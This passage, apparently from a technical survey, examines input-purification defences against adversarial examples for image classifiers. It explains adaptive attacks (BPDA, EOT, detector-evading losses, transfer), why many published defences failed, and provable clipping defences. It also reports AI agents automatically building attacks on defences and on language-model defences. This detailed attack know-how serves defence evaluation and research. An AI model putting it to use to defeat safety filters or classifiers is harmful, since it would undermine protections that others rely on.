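G withstands every attack on x exactly when C gives the correct class at every point of the reachable set R(x). Whether it does depends on the size of R(x) and its distance from C's decision boundary, the border of the region where C gives the correct class.

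Suppose P shrinks distances by a factor k, so that a perturbation of size ε moves the purified input by at most kε, and the boundary is at distance r from P(x). If kε is less than r, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. A small k is not enough, because a purifier that brings inputs closer together may also bring them closer to the boundary. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, halving only the attacker's changes preserved the correct class, but a real purifier cannot separate those changes from the rest of the image. If it halves every pixel value, the attacker's shift falls from 2 to 1, but the clean score also falls, from 1.5 to 0.75 (taking the constant b as zero), so the class still flips.

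Tests with perturbations made for C alone give little information about the reachable set. Let P mirror every image from left to right. A mirrored dog is still a dog, so assume the mirrored image also scores 1.5. Every weight in the example is 0.01 or −0.01. If half of the pixels have a weight with the same sign as their mirror partner's weight and half have the opposite sign, the contributions of an attack made for C cancel out after mirroring. The score stays at 1.5, and the purifier seems to have removed the attack completely. But mirroring offers no protection, because it doesn't change the distances between images. An attacker who mirrors the perturbation before adding it still lowers the score by the full 2.

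### Following the gradient through the purifier

When P is smooth, the attacker can apply the chain rule to the whole system. With z = P(x), the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇_z L,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of P, the table of how fast each output value of P changes with each input value. Standard machine-learning software computes this product automatically. If P is a blur, multiplying by Jᵀ blurs the gradient too. Fine patterns that P would erase mostly vanish from the gradient, while broad patterns that P preserves remain. PGD therefore builds a perturbation that survives the blur, and the attacker does not have to work out which patterns those are.

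According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, this is often enough to defeat a smooth purifier. It can also work better than more elaborate methods. Croce and colleagues re-tested a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it in a few steps with a generative model. Its developers had tested it using an approximation of its gradient and reported a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10. The purifier consisted only of forward passes through a network, so the real gradient was available, and Croce and colleagues used it to reduce robust accuracy to 33.7%.

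### When gradients mislead

Many purifiers have no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the purifier rounds its input.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a purifier that runs a network many times in a row.

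One defence that Croce and colleagues examined shows how much misleading gradients can inflate reported robustness. It changes each input so that the classifier becomes more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, this leaves every prediction unchanged, so G and C have the same adversarial examples. Yet the developers reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. The high confidence makes the gradients almost vanish. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the purifier. When they made perturbations for the bare classifier and applied them to the defended one, accuracy was 63.7% for both.

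Several symptoms point to gradient masking. Two appeared in the car-key results, where a one-step attack beat iterative ones and accuracy stopped falling as the budget grew. Another is a gradient attack that does worse than a query-only attack, despite using more information. Other signs are random sampling that finds adversarial examples PGD missed, and inputs that survive an attack with no limit on the perturbation.

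### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

BPDA supplies a direction where the purifier's own gradient is useless. The attacker picks a smooth function Q that behaves roughly like P and uses it only to compute gradients. Starting from x₀ = x, each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Compute z = P(xₜ) with the real purifier.
2. Run C on z and compute the gradient of the loss at that point, g = ∇_z L(z, y).
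3. Pass g back through Q instead of P, by multiplying it by the transposed Jacobian of Q at xₜ. Call the result h.
4. Set xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(h)), as in ordinary PGD.
5. Check C(P(xₜ₊₁)). Stop if the class is wrong, and otherwise return to step 1.

Many purifiers return an image close to their input, and for these Q can be the identity function, Q(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so h = g. The attacker purifies the image, finds a change to the purified image that would raise the loss, and makes that change to the unpurified image.

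A one-dimensional example with rounding shows why this works. The input is a single grey value between 0 and 1, and P rounds it to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The classifier answers "light" above 0.58 and "dark" otherwise. The attacker starts from a dark input at 0.55, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.03, and uses the loss L(z) = z − 0.58, which is positive when the classifier is wrong.

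| Step | xₜ | P(xₜ) | Loss | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0 | 1 | dark |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0 | 1 | dark |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | light |

Rounding is flat except at its jumps, so the true gradient is zero and PGD would stay at 0.55. BPDA treats rounding as a line of slope 1, so the input keeps increasing until it crosses the jump at 0.625. The loss does not change during the first two steps, so an attacker who stopped because of this would have missed the adversarial example.

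The attacker has to keep the real purifier in the forward pass. An attacker who used the identity there too, and stopped at the first apparent success, would stop at 0.61. The classifier alone labels that value "light", but the real system rounds it to 0.5 and still outputs "dark". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports the same problem with real defences. Using the approximation in both passes was many times less effective against one of them and did not work at all against another.

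In this example, rounding also changes robustness by moving the complete system's boundary between "dark" and "light" up from 0.58 to 0.625. The dark input at 0.55 is now 0.075 from the boundary instead of 0.03, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can no longer change its class. BPDA would raise the input to 0.60 and fail because no adversarial example exists within that budget. But a light input at 0.65 is now only 0.025 from the boundary instead of 0.07, and a light input at 0.60 is misclassified even without an attack. With many pixels the effect is more complicated, but rounding still helps some inputs and hurts others.

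The choice of Q matters when P changes its input a lot. In the car-key defence, the multiplier at γ = 0.1 is −0.475, so raising the input while γ stays fixed lowers the output. Using the identity as Q would therefore point the attacker's gradient in the wrong direction. A better Q keeps the multiplier's formula but replaces only its sign function with a smooth curve from −1 to 1, such as tanh(cγ) with a fairly large constant c.

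BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It also gets weaker when the identity has to replace a long loop. Croce and colleagues encountered this problem with a purifier that takes several gradient steps of its own, and they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes BPDA with the identity as ineffective against diffusion purifiers, which remove noise with a generative model. A defence that has survived only BPDA with the identity may therefore fall to a better approximation.

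### Expectation over Transformation

Some purifiers make random choices, such as how to crop an image or what noise to add. The attacker usually knows the distribution of these choices but not the draw that the system will make. EOT therefore looks for a perturbation that works well on average. If r stands for the random draw, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

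∇ E[L(C(P_r(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · [∇L(C(P_r₁(x)), y) + … + ∇L(C(P_rₖ(x)), y)].

PGD then steps in the direction of this estimate. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss at a rate of 3 in half the draws and reduces it at a rate of 1 in the other half. The average rate is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel value. A single draw gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average of 16 independent draws does so only about 1% of the time.

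The number of draws needed depends on the defence. In their tests of random defences, Croce and colleagues used 4 draws per step for one, 16 for another and 200 for the generative purifier. An attacker can easily combine EOT with BPDA if a purifier is both random and non-differentiable. With k draws, EOT makes each step take k times as much computation, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not consider a defence more robust because it takes ten times as long to attack.

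An evaluator can measure how much of a defence's apparent strength comes from randomness by fixing the random draws. Carlini and colleagues recommend doing this first, because an attack that fails even without randomness probably has a fault that more averaging will not correct. Croce and colleagues fixed the draws in a purifier that compares altered copies of an image, and accuracy under attack fell by two points, from 58.4% to 56.4%.

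### Attacking a detector and a classifier together

Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of purifying them, and some, like the car-key system, do both. The attacker must then make the classifier choose a wrong class while keeping the suspicion score D below the detector's threshold τ. Let the margin m be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so that m is positive when the classifier errs.

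An obvious approach is to maximise a weighted sum such as m − D, but this can lead the search astray. With τ = 1, compare two candidate inputs:

| Candidate | m | D | m − D | Smaller of m and τ − D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | −2 | detected |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | successful attack |

The sum ranks A first, although the detector catches it. The smaller of m and τ − D ranks B first, because it is positive only if the attack meets both goals. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations had used inconsistent loss functions, so an attack could maximise the loss perfectly and still fail.

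An attacker can also avoid having to balance fooling the classifier against evading a detector. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and perturbs the input until its representation at some inner layer of the network matches that of the chosen image. The later layers then process the input as a member of the other class, and a detector that relies on the same representation is unlikely to flag it. Tramèr and colleagues used such "feature adversaries" against several detectors.

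Extra terms in the loss can be a handicap when the attacker doesn't need them. Croce and colleagues tested a purifier that adjusts each input until a discriminator, a network trained to recognise adversarial inputs, finds it less suspicious. The developers' adaptive attack had combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output, and it did no better than an attack that ignored the defence. But this discriminator only guides the purifier and never rejects anything, so the attacker has no need to satisfy it. Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system using BPDA and got these results:

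| Dataset | Classifier alone | Purified, attack made for the classifier | Purified, attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

CIFAR-100 contains small images in a hundred classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. On both CIFAR datasets, the purifier seems to help against an attack designed for the classifier alone, but it reduces robustness when the attack accounts for the purifier. On SVHN, it helps even against the attack that accounts for it. However, the classifier there was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could reach more than 40% accuracy under attack with standard adversarial training.

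### Attacking one purifier to defeat another

An attack built against one purifier can also work against others, so keeping the purifier secret or switching between several at random may not stop an attacker. Wang and colleagues used PGD and EOT to build perturbations against one diffusion purifier, then applied them unchanged to systems with eight other purifiers: a mean filter, Gaussian noise followed by a filter, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that all the systems had classified correctly before the attack.

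The classifier behind the purifier was the same throughout, so the attacker already knew that part of the system. Perturbations made against weak purifiers also transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion methods. Even so, keeping the purifier secret seems to add little protection if the attacker knows the classifier and can develop attacks on a strong purifier of their own.

### Why published evaluations failed

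*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving accuracy at 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their published claims held.

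Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure, although most had already been tested with an adaptive attack. All but one of the teams that developed these defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

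Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs. Others had left the purifier out of the gradient computation or added terms to the loss that made it harder to maximise. Several had combined their defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives by itself. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the network learns to resist only that weak attack.

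The problem also affects defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 such defences, most of which had been tested only against fixed or generic attacks.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a number of checks to catch such mistakes. Some of them test the attack rather than the defence:

| Check | What a bad result suggests |
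|---|---|
| Run the same attack on a similar model without the defence | If it fails there too, the attack is faulty |
| Keep the non-differentiable step but remove the rest of the defence | If the model still looks robust, that step is masking gradients |
| Raise the ℓ∞ budget to 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1 | Accuracy above guessing is impossible, since every image can become plain grey |
| Try attacks that use no gradients, and perturbations made for a similar model | If these do better than PGD, the gradients are misleading |
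| Start from at least ten random points | If results vary a lot, one start is not enough |

An attack also needs enough steps to converge. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to do so within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks that can only query the model may need more than 100,000.

Passing every check does not make a defence robust. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, and say that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass. A defender has to argue that no attack works, because a single working attack is enough to break the defence. A mathematical proof can rule out attacks within a set budget on particular inputs, but usually only for networks designed with the proof in mind and often at much smaller budgets.

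### Seven purifiers under adaptive attack

Of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-examined, seven purify the input and two change the model. All run in a loop, so they have more freedom to repair an image than a one-pass purifier does. Croce and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the procedure and all the parameters, but not the random numbers, and chose a suitable attack for each defence. The results below are for the seven purifiers on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

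| What the purifier does to the input | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the preferred class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the answers for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
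| Lowers a discriminator's suspicion | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores the natural similarity of altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Most of the robustness in the re-tested column comes from the classifier. The four purifiers that score above 40% are all paired with an adversarially trained network, and none improves on that network alone. The generative purifier is the exception, raising an ordinary classifier from 0% to 33.7%, though this gain is an upper bound. The differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are too small to mean much. Croce and colleagues had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512 for the purifier that compares altered copies, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

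One easily overlooked mistake helped inflate the figures. Several teams had run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the bare classifier and fed the results to the defended system. When AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier, it returns the original image by default. This happens for most images when the classifier is robust, so the teams had largely measured accuracy on clean inputs. Croce and colleagues found a clear example in one of the two defences that change the model. It scored 60.9% on images from AutoAttack but 52.2% on images from an attack that always returns its best attempt. The underlying classifier scored 53.9%.

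An attacker may benefit from keeping perturbations that fail against the bare classifier, since an image that nearly fools it may well succeed once a purifier is added. The purifier changes every input slightly, and a small change in the wrong direction can move an input near the decision boundary across it.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

A purifier that withstands adaptive attacks still has to compete with adversarial training. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and it lists a lower figure if someone finds a better attack. Bunzel gives the averages for its four main categories as of July 2026:

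| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, a very large WideResNet-94-16, scores 75.28%, more than twice the 33.7% of the generative purifier with an ordinary classifier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model with the same architecture first, so the exact ranking depends on when and how one reads the leaderboard. A purifier in front of one of these networks should at least beat the network alone.

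*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in a review of the field that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and that robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over well to others. A network trained against small ℓ∞ changes may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. A purifier could help in such a case even if it cannot match 75% on the standard benchmark.

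### Can AI agents do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models acting as agents, writing and running code by themselves, can produce such attacks. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and another 24 that the creators of a Google self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images. The attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of its value on the clean images.

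The agents worked through four tasks: run the defence on an image, make the computation differentiable, attack with FGSM and extend the attack to PGD. The best agent on the real defences in this early version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When it got stuck on the second task, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable step with no obvious replacement, the situation that calls for BPDA. In one case, the agent made up a gradient by adding together the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When gradients were misleading, it never found a remedy.

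Results had improved by the time of the final version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The gap between exercises and real code partly reflects software engineering problems. In the early version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that release. The 63% of real defences that survived the ensemble are therefore not necessarily robust, and many may have survived because their code was untidy.

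An automated attack is cheap enough to try on any new purifier, since the early version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The 37% figure comes from 2025 models, and later ones can do more than apply known methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 invented attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

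## Clipping small changes spread over the whole input

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In a simple enough problem, though, a defender can prove a limit on what any attacker can do. In *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) study such a problem, in which the attacker may change every number in the input by up to ε and the defender clips once. Knowing about the clipping does not help the attacker in this setting.

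### What to clip

Clipping each pixel to the valid range, such as 0 to 1, does not remove adversarial perturbations. Attacks such as BIM and PGD already keep every pixel in that range, so clipping leaves the attacked image unchanged.

Puranik and colleagues instead clip the difference between the input and a template, the average input of a class. They assume that the defender knows the template μₖ of every class k, and that an input from class k has the form

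X = μₖ + e + N,

where e is the attacker's perturbation, at most ε in every coordinate, and N is random noise. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

The defender knows neither the class nor e. The generalised likelihood-ratio test, a standard statistical method, estimates both together. For each class, it finds the allowed perturbation that makes the input most probable, then chooses the class with the highest probability. With Gaussian noise, this perturbation minimises the squared length of the remaining noise, X − μₖ − e.

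This has a simple solution. Let r be the residual X − μₖ in one coordinate. If r lies between −ε and ε, the attacker could have caused all of it, so the estimated perturbation is r and nothing remains. If r is larger, the estimate stops at ε or −ε. The estimated perturbation is therefore the residual clipped to ±ε, and what remains is

g(r) = sign(r) · max(0, |r| − ε).

This operation, called soft-thresholding, sets values of magnitude at most ε to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by ε. With ε = 1, a residual of 0.7 becomes 0 and a residual of 3 becomes 2. For each class, the likelihood-ratio rule sums the squared remainders over all coordinates, then picks the class with the smallest sum.

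In effect, the rule subtracts each class's estimated perturbation from the input to make one purified copy per class, then checks which copy lies closest to its class's template. It takes no gradient steps and never changes a value by more than ε, whereas the gate in the car-key defence could change a value by hundreds of times the attacker's budget.

### Three rules on one attacked input

One of the examples in the paper has two equally common classes, A and B, with templates μ and −μ. Each input has ten coordinates, and

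μ = (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5),

with ε = 1 and σ = 0.5. There is one strong coordinate, which the attacker cannot push past zero on average, and there are nine weak ones, which the attacker can.

Without an attacker, the best rule is to pick the nearer template, which is equivalent to computing the linear score μ₁X₁ + … + μ₁₀X₁₀ and choosing A if it is positive. Suppose an input from class A has no noise and the attacker lowers every coordinate by 1. The defender receives 1 in the strong coordinate and −0.5 in each weak one.

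| | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, strong coordinate | −1 | 3 |
| Residual, each weak coordinate | −1 | 0 |
| Squared distance to the template | 10 | 9 |
| Remainder, strong coordinate | 0 | 2 |
| Remainder, each weak coordinate | 0 | 0 |
| Cost after clipping | 0 | 4 |

The plain rule incorrectly classifies the input as B. The likelihood-ratio rule classifies it as A, because an attacker could have produced this input from A's template but not from B's.

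A minimax rule, which minimises the error under the worst attack, also classifies this input correctly. It soft-thresholds the template μ instead of the residual, which gives (1, 0, …, 0), and uses the result as the weights of a linear score. The nine weak coordinates therefore have no effect, and the input scores 1, so it is classified as A.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that no classifier does better in the worst case. The proof gives the attacker a simple strategy. The attacker subtracts 1 from the strong coordinate and 0.5 from each weak one for inputs from A, and adds the same amounts for inputs from B. The weak coordinates then average zero in both classes and carry no information about the class. In the strong coordinate, the classes are centred on 1 and −1, each two standard deviations from the midpoint.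 The best possible classifier then errs 2.3% of the time, and the minimax rule errs no more than that under any attack. The bound also covers purifiers that run in a loop and networks of any size.

### Why knowing the defence does not help

The plain rule is a linear score with positive weights, so the worst attack on class A lowers every coordinate by the full ε. The minimax rule's weights are also positive, except for some that are zero, and changing those coordinates doesn't affect its score. The same attack is therefore the worst for both rules.

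The likelihood-ratio rule is not linear, but Puranik and colleagues proved that this attack is also the worst one for it. Consider a coordinate where μᵢ is positive and the true class is A. It adds

g(2μᵢ + Nᵢ + eᵢ)² − g(Nᵢ + eᵢ)²

to the cost of B minus the cost of A. The attacker wants this difference to be as small as possible. The function g(r)² is flat near zero and gets steeper on both sides, so the difference between its values at two points a fixed distance apart never falls as both points move to the right. Lowering eᵢ can therefore only help the attacker, who should go all the way to −ε. The argument works in each coordinate separately and for every value of the noise, so an attacker who can see the noise has no better option either.

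Most of the purifiers in the previous section looked strong until attackers accounted for them. Here, the perturbation made for the undefended classifier is already the worst one for the defended system, so testing with it measures the true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound.

With three or more classes, knowing the rule can help the attacker choose which wrong class to aim for. Many small differences between two templates can add up and make a class an easy target under the plain rule, but under the likelihood-ratio rule at low noise, only differences larger than 2ε matter. Puranik and colleagues give an example with three classes and 20 coordinates in which their formulas give different targets for the two rules, even though the attacker starts from the same class. An attacker who can see the noise only has to try the worst two-class attack for each wrong class in turn, because if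 none of these works, no perturbation within the budget will.

### Error rates and the price on clean inputs

Under the plain rule, a clean input from A has an average score of 2² + 9 × 0.5² = 6.25, with a standard deviation of 1.25 from the noise. The average is five standard deviations above zero, so errors are extremely rare. The attack lowers the score by 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5, which brings the average to −0.25, so the rule misclassifies more than half of the attacked inputs from A.

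The table also includes a half-strength attack, which changes each coordinate by 0.5 while the defender still prepares for a change of 1. The figures for the likelihood-ratio rule are approximate.

| Rule | No attack | Half-strength attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 in 10 million | 0.8% | 58% |
| Likelihood-ratio | 7 in a million | 0.2% | 9% |
| Minimax | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

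The minimax rule makes about 110 times as many errors on clean inputs as the plain rule. All these errors come from discarding the nine weak coordinates, which contribute 2.25 of the 6.25 points in the plain score. Each weak coordinate is a perturbation-sensitive feature, since it averages 0.5 in favour of the correct class without an attack and 0.5 against it under the full attack. At about the same time as Ilyas and colleagues published their account, Bhagoji and colleagues observed that such features arise when the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the noise. When the two match, as with an ℓ2 budget and noise that is equally strong in every direction, the same classifier is best at every budget, so the defence adds no errors on clean inputs.

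An error rate of 3 in 100,000 is still tiny, but clipping can raise the error on clean inputs much more. *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives an example with ε = 1 and σ = 1 in which two of 20 coordinates have a mean of 1.1 and the other 18 have a mean of 0.9. The minimax rule discards the 18 coordinates whose means are just below the budget. This reduces the error under the full attack from 63% to 44% but raises the error on clean inputs from 2 in 100,000 to 6%. Under an attack at half strength, the minimax rule errs 20% of the time and the plain rule 3%. Few defenders would accept this unless they expected attacks at the full budget most of the time.

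The likelihood-ratio rule is a compromise because it still uses the weak coordinates when the attacker has not used the whole budget. In simulations of the 20-coordinate example, it made fewer errors than the minimax rule when the attack was weaker than planned. Under the full attack it does worse, because the weak coordinates add noise in favour of the wrong class. In the ten-coordinate example, the attack moves the residual from the correct template to exactly −1 on average, so the noise pushes it past the clipping limit half the time and leaves a remainder. The residual from the wrong template is near 0 and usually leaves no remainder. As the noise gets smaller, this effect disappears and the likelihood-ratio rule approaches the minimax rule.

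Halving the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.25 would reduce the minimax rule's error under attack from 2.3% to 0.003%, but raise the plain rule's from 58% to 66%. The attack pushes the plain rule's average score below zero, so with less noise, fewer scores land above zero by chance.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. The minimax rule relies on one of ten coordinates, so an attacker who may change a single coordinate by any amount can defeat it completely.

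### What is missing for deep networks

Images have no ready-made templates. The average of many dog photographs is a blur, and any one photograph differs from it by far more than 8/255 at most pixels. Clipping up to 8/255 off each difference would barely reduce it, and what remained would mostly reflect the dog's position, the lighting and the background.

The likelihood-ratio method needs the probability of an image under each class and a search for the perturbation that makes this probability highest. A good generative model could supply the probabilities instead of templates, but the search would generally have no formula like clipping, so the defender would again need an optimisation loop. The proof that one attack is worst for every rule would also fail, because it relies on each coordinate having a fixed direction that favours the wrong class. In a deep network, this direction can change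 with the values of the other pixels.

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated how much error is unavoidable on real images. An attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same image if they lie within 2ε of each other, and a classifier can give that image only one label. By pairing up as many such images as possible, they obtained a minimum error rate for any classifier on the sample. For each of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. With an ℓ∞ budget, the two classes were so well separated that the bound was uninformative. With an ℓ2 budget, adversarially trained networks made clearly more errors than the minimum at larger budgets, especially on CIFAR-10. Overlap between classes therefore does not explain the limits of present defences, at least on these samples, although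 the calculation does not show how to build a better classifier.

### Keeping only the largest coefficients

A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to which Madhow and Pedarsani belong, has tried to get a similar effect without templates. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, rely on the fact that a few wavelets, small wave-like patterns of different sizes and positions, can represent most natural images well. Their front end, a purifier built into the start of the classifier, works in three steps:

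1. Write the image as a sum of N wavelets, each with its own coefficient.
2. Keep the K coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Turn the result back into an image and classify it.

An ℓ∞ perturbation is spread over all N wavelets, so discarding the small coefficients removes most of it. If the attacker cannot change which K coefficients the front end keeps, the output is the image plus the part of the attack that lies in those K wavelets. Marzi and colleagues proved that this holds when the smallest coefficient kept is greater than 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) of any wavelet. For a linear classifier with random weights, an attack that ignores the front end then retains only about K/N of its effect.

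An attacker who knows the defence can do better by working out which part of the classifier's weights survives the front end and moving each pixel according to the sign of that part. The attack's effect still shrinks roughly in proportion to K/N, but with an extra factor that grows slowly with N.

Marzi and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They kept 2% of the coefficients. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and ε was 0.25.

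| | No front end | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attack that ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attack that takes it into account | 0% | 94.62% |

Knowing the front end lets an attacker double the error rate, from 2.69% to 5.38%, but the defence still works. The attack took a single step and assumed the surviving coefficients would stay the same, so an iterative attack might cause more errors.

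In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to neural networks by treating a network as linear near each input. They trained a four-layer network on all ten digits, keeping 3.5% of the coefficients, and attacked it with ε = 0.2 on pixels between 0 and 1. For each attack, they tried BPDA with the identity and two versions that used the front end's own projection, then reported the most damaging result. Accuracy was 75.0% under iterative FGSM and 61.0% under PGD with 100 random starts, compared with 5.1% for the undefended network. This is a real improvement, but on one of the easiest image datasets, and they acknowledge that they used only simple data and small networks.

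### Polarising front ends

Removing small coefficients doesn't stop a perturbation from altering the large ones. For example, an attack can raise a coefficient from 5 to 5.3, and the defence keeps the extra 0.3. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by rounding each filter's output to one of a few levels.

A filter with weights w turns an image patch into a single number, and an ℓ∞ perturbation can change that number by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Suppose the outputs for clean images fall into clusters separated by gaps of more than 2ε‖w‖₁. If the front end places a rounding threshold in the middle of each gap, no perturbation within the budget can move an output across a threshold. The classifier then receives the same numbers with and without the attack. In this ideal case, the defender doesn't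 need to know anything about the classes.

Natural data do not form such clusters by themselves, so Bakiskan and colleagues trained the filters to produce them. An extra term in the training loss first pushed the outputs away from zero, and another then pushed them away from the two thresholds, towards −1, 0 and 1. Finally, they froze the filters, switched on the rounding and trained the classifier on the rounded values.

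They attacked the finished system with BPDA, using the identity in place of the rounding. PGD had 20 random starts of 100 steps each.

| Data and model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, adversarial training | 97.5% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, polarising | 99.1% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, adversarial training | 83.8% | 77.9% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
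| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, polarising | 87.3% | 69.4% | 54.9% | 44.5% |

The undefended networks' accuracy fell to almost 0% under PGD. The polarising front end kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training, but it was much less robust on both datasets. Its accuracy also kept dropping as the attacks got stronger. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell by 25 points from FGSM to PGD, compared with 4 points for adversarial training. An even stronger attack might well lower the front end's accuracy further.

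Bakiskan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect clusters, since any output near a threshold lets part of the perturbation through. The trained filters also resembled single pixels. Such filters suit handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black or white, but colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10 have many intermediate values, and Bakiskan and colleagues left that dataset as an open problem.

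### Sparse codes for colour images

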